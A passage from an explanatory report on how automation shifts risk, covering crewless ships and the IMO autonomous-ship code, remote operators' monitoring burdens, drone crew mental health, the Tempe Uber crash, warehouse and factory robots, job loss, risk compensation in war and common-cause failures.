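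Some human error would probably move to a control centre, possibly hundreds of miles away, where the operator would know less about what was happening aboard. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, warn that an operator on shore can't sense the ship directly and may become distracted during long periods of monitoring. The drone pilot at Nogales had a similar problem when he did not realise that the drone's engine had stopped.

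Other errors happen long before anyone takes the helm. Seven of the groundings were mostly due to wrong or outdated charts, which could mislead a computer as easily as an officer. Jammed satellite navigation could also mislead either. Five of the floodings were mostly due to corroded pipes or poor design, and seven of the fires followed poor maintenance. Poor maintenance may be harder to correct on a ship that sails for weeks with nobody aboard.

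Safety devices also don't always work as designers intend. Most of the tired officers in the accident reports should have had a lookout beside them and an alarm to check that they were awake, but neither prevented the accident. Software won't fall asleep, so it should prevent some of these accidents, but people still have to design it, maintain it and leave its alarms switched on.

### The people who remain exposed

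Fishing crews would still be at sea, since De Vos and colleagues think much of the work on fishing vessels may be too complex to automate. A quarter of serious accidents to these vessels ended with the loss of the vessel. When a large ship hits a small one, most of the deaths are likely to be on the small one. Replacing the large ship's crew with software could make fishing safer if the software kept a better lookout than the crew, or more dangerous if it missed small boats. Wróbel and colleagues point out that the international collision rules require more than radar for keeping a lookout.

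Crewless ships would also need people to board them at times. In the concept that Wróbel and colleagues describe, a full crew boards before the ship reaches port, to moor it and do other difficult work. The crew would be aboard for hours instead of weeks, but they might have to climb from a small boat onto a large, moving ship. In bad weather they might be unable to board, and the ship would have to wait at anchor.

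If something went wrong on a ship without a crew, salvage teams and firefighters would have to do the crew's work. In 18 of the 33 groundings, the ship needed outside help even with a crew aboard. If firefighters boarded a burning ship to save its cargo, the danger would move from the crew to them. The owner could instead let the ship burn. That would be easier to justify with nobody aboard, but harder if the ship was full of oil or blocking a harbour.

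A crewless ship that stops when something fails could endanger people on the coast, because a ship without power can drift onto rocks or into a bridge. Thieme and colleagues warn that stopping is not always the safest way for a system to fail, and the definition of maritime safety they use includes people who live or work near water. Three of the 100 accidents that Wróbel and colleagues examined caused serious environmental damage.

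### Rescue by passing ships

A ship's master has a legal duty to help people in distress, which would be difficult without a crew aboard. Someone who has been in cold water for an hour may be too weak to climb a ladder or fasten a harness. A crew can launch a boat, lift the person aboard and give first aid. A remote operator could bring the ship close, call for help and perhaps lower equipment, but would depend on the survivors to use it.

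Wróbel and colleagues studied ship collisions, including one in which a crew had to abandon ship. They concluded that the survivors would have been in more danger if the other ship had carried no crew. They also expect crewed and crewless ships to share the sea indefinitely, because yachts, fishing boats and cruise ships will always carry people.

Neither study estimates how many lives cargo crews save, although the number could reverse the result. Removing the crews from all cargo ships would save no lives overall if those crews now rescue 121 people a year who would otherwise die, and crewless ships could save none of them, because the change prevents only 121 deaths a year among crews. A single overcrowded migrant boat can carry more than 121 people.

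The true loss would be smaller if crewless ships could save some of these people, or if another vessel was nearby. Fewer seafarers would also need rescuing. Records from rescue centres could show how often a cargo ship was the only vessel close enough to help, and whether its crew had to do more than bring the ship alongside.

### The international code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) contains the text. The code is voluntary, took effect on 1 July, and covers cargo ships, including those with people aboard. Its baseline is the safety people expect of a conventional ship.

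Under the code, every ship must have one human master at a time, who may be on shore if nobody is aboard. Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those of seafarers, and training for remote work. They must be able to override the automation and have enough time and information to understand the situation before they take over. The code does not specify how many ships one person can safely supervise.

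A ship that can no longer operate within its limits should enter a "fallback state", which its designers have chosen and assessed in advance. Operators must be able to drop the anchor remotely in an emergency. Ships also need towing gear that works remotely or automatically, unless there is another quick way to deploy it. These rules address the danger of a drifting ship, although an anchor is little use in deep water.

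For fire, the code calls for independent ways to detect and confirm it, remote control of the firefighting equipment, and information for outside firefighters. To protect visitors, it must be possible to switch off the extinguishing system before anyone enters a compartment, and machinery must not start remotely while someone is working on it. The two workers who boarded driverless trucks in Western Australia lacked this protection against remote starts. For flooding, a monitoring system should show which compartments have taken in water, but it does not replace the people who used to close a valve or patch a pipe.

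The master still has a duty to rescue people, and each ship needs a plan for doing so. Survivors must be able to use the rescue equipment without a crew's help, shelter safely aboard and talk to the control centre. The code doesn't specify how a ship should lift an unconscious person from the water. It also states that the master should be physically aboard whenever other people are, but a master on shore could not be aboard when the ship picked up survivors.

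The code's main rule on risk assessment mentions risks to "persons on board, the environment, and the safety of" the ship, but not to people on other vessels or on shore. Other rules fill part of this gap by requiring, for example, that a fallback state not endanger human life or other ships. But a company that followed only the main rule could leave a fishing crew out of its assessment. Depending on how the ship operates, its national authority can also waive the code's chapters on fire and rescue, though the duties in older treaties would still apply.

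IMO planned to set up a working group in December 2026 to organise a period of learning from experience, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). It aims to adopt a mandatory version of the code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

### Experience so far

Until the code took effect, crewless ships depended on experimental approvals and arrangements with individual countries, according to gCaptain. IMO describes a growing number of tests as successful. The tests are encouraging evidence that the ships can navigate, but a few successful voyages reveal little about rare fires, floods and collisions. If one conventional ship in 1,000 sank each year (an invented rate), 50 crewless ships would have to sail for about 60 years without sinking before their owners could be 95 per cent confident that crewless ships sank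 less often.

Many of the ships now in development will still have people aboard. Kei (2026), a vice president of ABS, which certifies ships, writes in *MASS Momentum* that the industry's attention has moved from fully crewless ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. Ships that keep their crews would still have people to fight fires and carry out rescues. But if crews stay aboard, even perfect navigation on every ship would prevent at most 36 of the 174 deaths a year, by de Vos and colleagues' estimate.

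## What happens to remote operators and to workers whose jobs change or disappear?

When people are taken out of trucks, aircraft and ships, someone usually still watches the machines from a distance. That person is safe from rockfalls and fires but has to step in when the automation fails. Other workers have changed jobs alongside the new machines, or lose their jobs.

### Watching and taking over

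A remote operator, like the drone pilot at Nogales, has only what the sensors pick up and the screen displays, and can't feel a wheel slip as a driver can. Pictures and commands also take time to travel. A signal relayed by a satellite in high orbit takes about a quarter of a second each way, so at least half a second passes between an event and the machine's response, even if the operator reacts instantly. A vehicle moving at 40 kilometres an hour covers more than 5 metres in that time.

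Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that engineers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. In the industrial plants and cockpits she had in mind, operators had to monitor the automatic system and take over when it failed, two tasks that automation itself makes harder.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An operator who once ran a plant smoothly by hand may overcorrect like a beginner after years of monitoring. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal running did. They also need to know what the process is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone answering an alarm may have to act at once. Bainbridge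 reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would lack their skills. A mine with driverless trucks may face the same problem when the last former drivers retire from its control room.

Monitoring fails for a different reason. Citing studies of attention, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Alarms can signal problems, but someone still has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, an operator can hardly check whether each decision is right.

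Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator, although nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. If stopping is cheap and simple, the system should stop by itself when a fault occurs. An aircraft in flight can't do that, so its operator has to stay ready to take over. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

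Her argument relies more on reasoning than on measurement, but experiments with drivers support part of it. Eriksson and Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), put 26 people in a driving simulator and prompted them to take back control from the automation when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and generally longer if they had been reading. An engineer who allows only for the average driver would leave the slowest ones without enough time. After taking the wheel, the driver still has to work out what the traffic is doing.

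Employers save more money if each person supervises several machines, but the risk of overload grows faster than the number of machines. Suppose that each machine needs help 2 per cent of the time (an invented figure), at random. In theory, one person could look after 50 machines, but only by working without a break and if no two machines ever needed help at once. With ten machines, the operator is needed for less than a fifth of a 12-hour shift, and two or more machines need help at the same time for about 12 minutes. With 30 machines, that overlap is about 87 minutes, roughly seven times as long. If a network fault stopped the whole fleet, every machine would need the same person's help at once.

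There is little field evidence on how many machines one operator can handle. Control-room operators at one underground mine ran between one and three loaders each, and they disagreed about whether this was more demanding than driving. One operator found it hard to concentrate after long periods of monitoring. Average workload is a poor guide because an operator can be underworked for most of a shift and overwhelmed for ten minutes.

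### Distress among drone crews

Remote work can also affect an operator's mental health. Much of the evidence comes from US Air Force crews who fly armed Predator and Reaper drones from bases in the United States. Enemy fire can't reach them, but they may track a person on screen, help kill that person and then examine the result.

*Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) surveyed pilots, sensor operators and intelligence coordinators, and compared the results with those of a 2010 survey. It used two questionnaires, one for general distress and one for symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), such as intrusive memories, avoidance and constant alertness.

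| | 2010 survey | 2012 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Operators who took part | 670 | 1,094 |
| Estimated response rate | 39% | 49% |
| Worked evening or night shifts | 43% | 82% |
| High distress | about 20% | 10.7% |
| High level of PTSD symptoms | 5% | 1.6% |

In 2010, 2 per cent of airmen in non-combat jobs at the same base had a high level of PTSD symptoms. Among soldiers returning from Iraq and Afghanistan, estimates ranged from 12 to 17 per cent. Drone crews were therefore more likely to report a high level of symptoms than the airmen in non-combat jobs, but much less likely than the returning soldiers.

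The fall between the two surveys may not be a real improvement. In 2010 researchers visited the units and handed out paper forms, while in 2012 operators answered anonymously online. About half the operators didn't respond in 2012, and they may have been in better or worse health than those who did. In both years, operators complained mainly about staffing, shifts and long hours, not combat. People who supervise trucks or ships around the clock could have the same complaints.

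Drone pilots replace pilots in cockpits, so they are better compared with those pilots than with returning soldiers. Psychiatric News' *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes no Matter What Type of Aircraft* (2013) describes a study in which Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared 12 mental health outcomes among 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft between 2003 and 2011. According to Time, they found no significant difference in diagnoses after adjusting for age, deployments, time in service and earlier mental health problems. On this evidence, moving a pilot from the cockpit to a control station removes the danger of a fatal crash without adding much risk of mental illness.

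Medical records probably understate illness in both groups, since a pilot with a mental health diagnosis can lose permission to fly. In Air Force records up to 2019, drone crew members who weren't pilots had a 32 per cent higher rate of PTSD diagnoses than airmen in other jobs, after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and deployments, while drone pilots had a lower rate. For a crew member who would otherwise have worked far from any fighting, drone work may have added a risk without removing one.

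The risk also depends on what crews see. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) covers 715 crew members who had witnessed at least one traumatic event as it happened. According to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019), 6.15 per cent of them had symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. The odds were higher for those who worked at least 51 hours a week, and the number of events in which bystanders died was also a predictor. This is not the rate for drone crews in general, because the sample excluded anyone who had not witnessed such an event.

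*The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) found that average depression and anxiety scores among 41 Israeli drone operators were below the level for a diagnosis, though a few of the operators could still have had severe symptoms. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, concluded that crews who carry out strikes feel more guilt than those who only watch, although their rates of diagnosed PTSD may not differ. Civilian operators don't kill people as part of their job, so employers can learn less about them from the PTSD figures than from the complaints about shifts and staffing.

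### Blame after the Tempe crash

An operator may also take the blame for an accident that other people helped to cause. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. Although she was in the car rather than a remote control room, she had the monitoring task that Bainbridge described.

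The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its safety drivers among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

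The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine takes the blame, even if they had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The safety driver deserved some of the blame, because her job was to watch the road and she looked away. But Uber had relied on one person for a task that Bainbridge had called "humanly impossible" 35 years earlier, and it had removed the colleague who might have noticed that she wasn't watching.

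*Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, uses a similar term, "liability sink", for an operator who absorbs blame for a system's outputs. It proposes that safety cases include diagrams showing who is responsible for each decision, action and omission, including developers, suppliers and regulators. *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* (Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli, 2023) compares the accident report with a bow-tie diagram, a standard way to map a hazard's causes and consequences. It concludes that the diagram would have left out several of the roles and causes in the report.

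Misplaced blame can also lead to further accidents. A company that treats a crash as one person's failure may replace that person and keep the design. The next operator would then have the same long, quiet shifts and the same few seconds to react.

### Warehouse robots and injuries

Automation can also change the work of people who don't supervise machines. In Amazon's robotic warehouses, machines do much of the heavy lifting and walking, while people pick the goods. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, analysed yearly injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2020. They found that robots were associated with a 40 per cent decrease in severe injuries (those that made workers miss days of work) and a 77 per cent increase in other injuries.

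Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the increase to a faster pace of work. During busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale, sprains and strains rose more in robotic warehouses than in traditional ones, relative to injuries such as cuts and fractures. The researchers also read thousands of online posts by workers, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025). Workers at robotic sites found the job less exhausting but more repetitive, and some described targets two to three times as high as those at traditional sites.

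Suppose a warehouse had 100 severe and 100 lesser injuries a year before it introduced robots. If these changed by the percentages Burtch and colleagues found, there would be 60 severe and 177 lesser injuries, raising the total from 200 to 237. The robots would still reduce the overall harm if one severe injury was at least as bad as two lesser ones.

Amazon did not choose at random which warehouses received robots, so the sites may have differed in other ways, such as the goods they handled or how managers responded to injuries. A strained back also counts as less severe if a manager gives the worker light duties instead of sending her home, so more use of light duties could produce part of the pattern without making anyone safer.

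This difference in definition also matters in a public dispute over Amazon's warehouses. OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* quotes a union coalition's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, more than 54 per cent above the rate at its other sites. Amazon prefers to count only injuries that require time off as serious, and objects to critics who include cases of restricted duties. If the coalition included those cases, its figure could be consistent with the results of Burtch and colleagues, because robots might reduce time off while increasing restricted duties.

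### Factory robots and deaths outside work

Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, studied the effects of factory robots, such as those that weld and paint, beyond the workplace in the United States from 2005 to 2011. There were no local counts of robots, so they estimated each area's exposure from the national growth of robots in each industry and the area's mix of industries in 1990. They also used the spread of robots in Europe to isolate the part of American growth that came from better technology rather than local conditions.

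These are their estimates for an increase of 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers:

| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| All recorded work injuries | 1.2 fewer per 100 full-time workers (−16%) |
| Injuries leading to time off, restricted duties or a transfer | 0.84 fewer per 100 full-time workers (−20%) |
| Injuries leading to time off | No significant change |
| Deaths from drug or alcohol abuse | +10.5% |
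| Days of poor mental health | +14.9% |
| Suicides | No significant change |

The actual increase in robots over the period was a little over a quarter as large, so its effects would have been proportionally smaller. The injury pattern is almost the reverse of the one at Amazon, where severe injuries fell and lesser ones rose. Robots may prevent strains when they take over repetitive welding, but may cause them when they deliver goods to pickers faster. A VoxDev article reports that industrial robots also made workplaces safer in Chinese cities.

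The injury results are more convincing than those on deaths. Gihleb and colleagues had about 446,000 yearly records from individual workplaces, and injury rates had not already been improving faster in the late 1990s in areas that later gained more robots. For deaths, they had only totals for each area, so they couldn't tell whether the people who died had lost a job to a robot or had ever worked in a factory.

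The average rate of deaths from drug or alcohol abuse in these figures is 390.6 per 100,000 people, almost half the American death rate from all causes at the time. Either the category is much broader than its name suggests or the scale is wrong, so the estimate of 10.5 per cent deserves caution. Other research gives it some support. Gihleb and colleagues cite one study that linked robots to more overdose deaths between 1993 and 2007, and another that found more opioid deaths after car plants closed.

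A study followed 6,228 people in Germany between 1994 and 2016. Greater exposure to robots reduced disability by 5 per cent and had no significant effect on life satisfaction or the mental demands of people's jobs. The researchers think the results differed from those in the United States because robots reduced employment and wages there, while Germany's growing service industries offset the lost factory jobs. If so, the harm comes mainly from losing work and income rather than from the robots themselves.

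### Should a safety case count job loss?

Losing a job can shorten a person's life. Sullivan and von Wachter, in *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), studied long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. Their death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the year after the job loss, and still 10 to 15 per cent higher twenty years later.

Even a small percentage increase in former drivers' death rate matters, because deaths from all causes are far more common than deaths at work. Automating the invented mine saved 0.010 lives a year. If 3 in 1,000 people of the drivers' age die each year from any cause (also invented), 100 former drivers would have 0.3 expected deaths a year. An increase of just over 3 per cent would cancel the saving, and an increase of 10 per cent would add three times as many deaths as automation prevented. However,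 the saving would continue for as long as the mine operated, while the harm would end with the generation that lost its jobs. Drivers who quickly found similar work might suffer little harm.

One argument for including job loss in safety cases rests on companies' own claims. When a mining company says it has protected its drivers, it is making a claim about particular people. If those drivers die sooner because they lost their jobs, they are no safer, and an analysis that covers only what happens at the mine will miss those deaths.

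On the other side, a truck's safety case covers the truck's hazards, and unemployment is not one of them. Workers would suffer the same harm if the mine closed or bought fewer, larger trucks, and nobody would expect a safety case to count it then. Safety engineers can't predict who will find work, and governments can do more about unemployment through benefits and retraining than an inspector can by rejecting a truck. An analyst who counted the harm from lost wages would also have to count the health benefits of higher incomes elsewhere. Such a count can be misused, as it was in 1992 when the White House budget office argued against a workplace health rule.

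The argument for leaving out job loss is persuasive if a company claims only that its trucks are safe to operate, but it doesn't support a claim that the former drivers are better off. A company that wants to make that claim should find out what happened to them. A mine could start by recording which of its drivers had work a year after they left, and at what pay. A company can also influence what happens to its former drivers. Gihleb and colleagues cite German research in which retrained factory workers with more exposure to robots were less likely to become unemployed.

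## Does safer work lead organisations to do more dangerous things?

Danger to workers limits how much dangerous work an organisation does. A mine may leave ore under an unstable wall because digging it would probably kill someone. If the mine can send a machine instead, the ore may be worth digging. Removing people may therefore lead an organisation to do more of the work, or to do it in worse conditions, as American coal mines did when remote control let them cut farther under unsupported roof.

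### When growth cancels the gain

Suppose that a job causes *r*₀ expected deaths per unit of work when people do it and *r*₁ when machines do, and that the amount of work changes from *Q*₀ to *Q*₁. Total expected deaths rise if

*Q*₁*r*₁ > *Q*₀*r*₀, which is the same as *Q*₁/*Q*₀ > *r*₀/*r*₁

At the invented mine, automation lowered expected deaths from 0.025 to 0.015 a year for the same output. If every risk rises in proportion to output, expected deaths would return to 0.025 a year once output grew by about 67 per cent (0.025 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 1.67), and further growth would push them higher. An owner who counts only driver deaths would miss this increase, because the automated mine has no drivers.

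The break-even point depends on how risk changes as output grows. If the chance of the large accident stays the same at any output, the mine could grow by 77 per cent before it lost the safety gain. If the extra ore is twice as dangerous to dig per tonne, growth of 33 per cent would cancel the gain.

A mine's extra ore may also replace ore from a mine that still has drivers and the old level of risk, which would reduce deaths overall. Prices, equipment and the size of the deposit limit output too, so few mines are likely to grow by two-thirds just because they no longer have drivers. Growth is a more serious concern where danger to people was the main limit on an activity.

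### The Peltzman effect

Most of the evidence on how people respond to extra protection comes from cars. In the 1960s the US government made several safety features compulsory, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) found signs that drivers took more risks afterwards. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he concluded that the rules had not reduced road deaths, because deaths among pedestrians and others outside cars offset any lives saved inside them. In Graham and Wiener's terms, this would be a risk transfer.

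The claim depends on an estimate of how many people would have died without the rules. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt* (2016), Peltzman recalls asking his research assistant to make that estimate, and the assistant couldn't find a benefit from the rules. Other researchers made different estimates. Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) cited several studies in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) reran Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some offsetting, but the direct benefit of the safety devices was much larger.

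*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) notes that most tests have found some offsetting, but that they relied on aggregate data, such as national totals. Totals can't show whether the people with safer cars were the ones who drove less carefully.

Racing drivers may respond more strongly to safety improvements. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. Between 1963 and 1973, safety changes on average left the number of driver casualties unchanged.

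On ordinary roads, drivers therefore seem more likely to offset part of a safety gain than all of it. Racing drivers gain much more from speed than commuters do, which may explain the difference. A company with production targets may be more like the racing driver. The risk of dying also limits how recklessly people drive, even when they trust their seat belts, but a manager who sends a driverless truck down a wet ramp doesn't face that risk.

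### War and the transfer of risk

Deaths among a country's own soldiers are one of the strongest reasons for its leaders not to fight. Shaw, in *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq* (2004), argues that Western governments have learned to avoid those deaths by bombing from high altitude and leaving much of the ground fighting to local allies. Civilians bear some of the risk instead. Shaw collected these estimates:

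| War | Western soldiers killed by the enemy | Enemy soldiers killed | Civilians killed directly by Western forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf, 1991 | 250 | 20,000–56,000 | 3,500 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Afghanistan, 2001–03 | 60 | Thousands or tens of thousands | 1,000–10,000 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 140 | 9,200 | 3,750–9,900 |

Damage to water, power and health services can kill many more people. Shaw gives a range of 60,000 to 111,000 such deaths for the 1991 war. He says the bombing of civilians is accidental only in a narrow sense, because planners don't intend any particular incident but know that some will happen.

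The table shows how unequal the risks were, but it doesn't show that protecting soldiers caused the civilian deaths. Shaw concedes that Western forces directly killed far fewer civilians in these wars than in Vietnam or Korea, and probably fewer civilians than enemy soldiers. Civilians were safer than in those older wars but in more danger than if there had been no war, so the argument depends on whether the wars would have happened if more Western soldiers had been at risk.

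Kahn raises a different objection in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). In the usual ethics of war, soldiers may kill each other because each side threatens the other. As Simpson (2015) summarises Kahn's argument, this justification fails if one side is in no danger, and its soldiers must then act more like police. Police officers can't shoot people simply for belonging to the other side. This objection would apply even if drones never led to an extra war.

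Removing soldiers from combat may also redirect the enemy's violence. Some critics of drones expect that opponents who can't reach soldiers will attack civilians in the country that sent the drones.

### Do drones make Americans more willing to use force?

In 1995 Bosnian Serb forces shot down an American pilot, Scott O'Grady, whose six days in hiding became a major news story. A Predator drone lost over Bosnia that August attracted much less attention. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, tested whether this difference affects people's support for using force. Critics had predicted a moral hazard, an insurance term for the carelessness of people who don't bear the full consequences of their actions.

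In the first experiment, 1,000 American adults imagined being the secretary of defense and chose between two possible attacks. A computer randomly varied six features of each attack, including the weapon, the goal, the chance of success and the risk to civilians. Each person judged five pairs, which gave 10,000 observations. People were less likely to choose ground troops than drones, but a high risk to civilians or a good chance of success affected their choices more.

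In the second, people read a news story about a planned attack on al Qaeda bases in Yemen by drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. Walsh and Schulzke ran it with a representative sample of 1,000 adults and another 1,202 people recruited online. In the representative sample, the odds of giving the attack the fullest support were 28 per cent lower for paratroopers than for drones. People expected more American casualties from the paratroopers' attack, but about the same chance of success and of civilian deaths. The preference for drones probably came from concern for the troops, although people had read in the story that drones would put no Americans at risk.

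Support for drones and for crewed aircraft did not differ significantly in either experiment. This comparison is the closer one to automation, because the main change is that the pilot is no longer aboard. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that Americans already regard air strikes as almost safe for the crew, because recent enemies have rarely been able to shoot down aircraft. Against a stronger enemy, removing the pilot might affect support more.

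A third experiment tested the moral hazard directly. About 1,150 people read about a plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge. Half were told that there were good alternatives to an American attack, such as supplying weapons, and half were told that the alternatives were unlikely to work. Good alternatives made people 10 to 20 per cent less likely to support an attack, whichever weapon it used. If drones made force seem to have no downside, people who read about drones should have ignored the alternatives. The effect was slightly weaker for drones than for ground troops. That difference was well within the margin of error and could be due to chance, but the experiment can't rule out a small moral hazard.

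Even the modest preference for drones over troops may partly reflect what people infer about the conflict from the choice of weapon. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, suspected this because leaders may choose drones where ground troops would be in particular danger. In three new experiments, they led people to believe that the weather had determined the choice, and support for drones and ground troops no longer differed.

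These experiments measure what the public would accept in hypothetical situations, not what leaders do, and leaders can order strikes without majority support. By one count in Walsh and Schulzke's book, the United States carried out four drone strikes in Pakistan in 2007, 34 in 2008 and 119 in 2010. The technology alone can't explain the increase, because the United States had been arming Predators since 2001. In 2008 it relaxed its rules, allowing strikes on groups of armed men who behaved like militants as well as on militant leaders identified by name. By 2012, under stricter rules, the number had fallen to 48. To tell how far drones increased the use of force, researchers would need to know how many of these strikes a president would have ordered if pilots or soldiers had been in danger, which no survey can show.

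### The case for taking soldiers out of danger

Supporters of drones reply that drones can spare civilians as well as pilots. A drone can watch a target for hours and wait until bystanders have left. The CIA armed the Predator partly because a cruise missile had to travel hundreds of miles, which gave the target time to leave and other people time to arrive. Walsh and Schulzke cite critics' estimates of up to 800 civilian deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, compared with the US military's estimate of 66,000 in Iraq between 2004 and 2009. The comparison is weak evidence about which kind of attack is safer for civilians, because the Iraqi figure covers a full-scale war and includes many people whom American forces did not kill.

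More frequent strikes can also cancel out the benefit of precision. If a drone strike killed half as many civilians as the attack it replaced (an invented figure), doubling the number of strikes would bring civilian deaths back to their old level. The number of drone strikes in Pakistan grew about thirtyfold in three years. Because the campaign used drones from the start, this growth doesn't show that more civilians died than other weapons would have killed, but it does show how quickly a government can more than double its strikes.

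Public expectations may have the opposite effect. In another of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, people who had read that a weapon was precise felt more regret about civilian deaths than those who had expected less precision, even though the number of deaths was the same. If voters judge drone strikes by a stricter standard, leaders have a reason to be more careful with them.

Another reply is that soldiers under fire may shoot too soon out of fear, whereas a machine has no life to protect. Menon and Alexander report the argument that autonomous systems might therefore break the rules of engagement less often. But they also report the concern that distance makes operators of remotely controlled aircraft more willing to attack.

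Menon and Alexander add that governments might become more willing to fight for humanitarian reasons. The United States began to withdraw from Somalia after losing 18 soldiers in 1993. In 2011, it carried out 145 drone strikes in six months in Libya, where American officials feared that the government would massacre civilians. If such a mission saves more people than it kills, the increase in military activity is a benefit, which a count of only the deaths it causes would miss. But governments can also use the same drones in wars fought for worse reasons, and leaders can describe almost any war as humanitarian.

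### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

Walsh and Schulzke include refusing to fight among the ways American citizens have restrained their leaders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and so can drone pilots thousands of miles away. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so nobody can refuse at that point.

A leader who wants to fire on a crowd of protesters needs many soldiers to obey. With autonomous weapons, a few people might be enough. Engineers could program the weapons to reject such an order, but whoever controls the software could remove the restriction. Human soldiers also commit crimes that nobody ordered, out of anger or panic, and replacing them with machines might prevent some of those. But losing soldiers' ability to refuse matters most in rare cases with many victims, so an average based on ordinary operations would hardly reflect that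 loss.

Governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 21 November the states instead asked a group of government experts to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and they will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

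The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

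Such a rule could keep in place someone who can refuse an order. It would not necessarily make leaders more reluctant to fight, because the person in control could be as far from danger as a drone pilot is now.

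## How can one failure harm many people at once?

A hundred driverless trucks running the same software can all make the same mistake at once, whereas a hundred human drivers don't all fall asleep in the same minute. Automation can therefore replace many small, separate accidents with rare ones that involve many machines. The machines in a fleet may also depend on the same control centre, wireless network, supplier or satellite signal.

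Engineers separate the cause of a common-cause failure into two parts, as Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The root cause is the basic fault, such as a programmer's error. The coupling factor is whatever the machines share that exposes them all to that fault, such as software, maintenance staff or location. Engineers can reduce the risk by making the fault less likely or by giving the machines less in common.

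### The same average, a different risk

Suppose each of 100 machines has a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous failure each day. On average, one machine fails per day, whether the failures are independent or all have one cause.

If they are independent, the chance that exactly *k* machines fail on the same day is

*P*(*k*) = C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100 − *k*)

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* machines out of 100. Adding up the chances for every *k* from 10 to 100 gives about 0.000000076. Ten or more machines would fail together about once in 13 million days, or 36,000 years. If all the failures have one cause, nothing happens on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day all 100 machines fail.

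Most fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. Engineers describe where with the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975:

*β* = rate of failures with a shared cause ÷ rate of all failures

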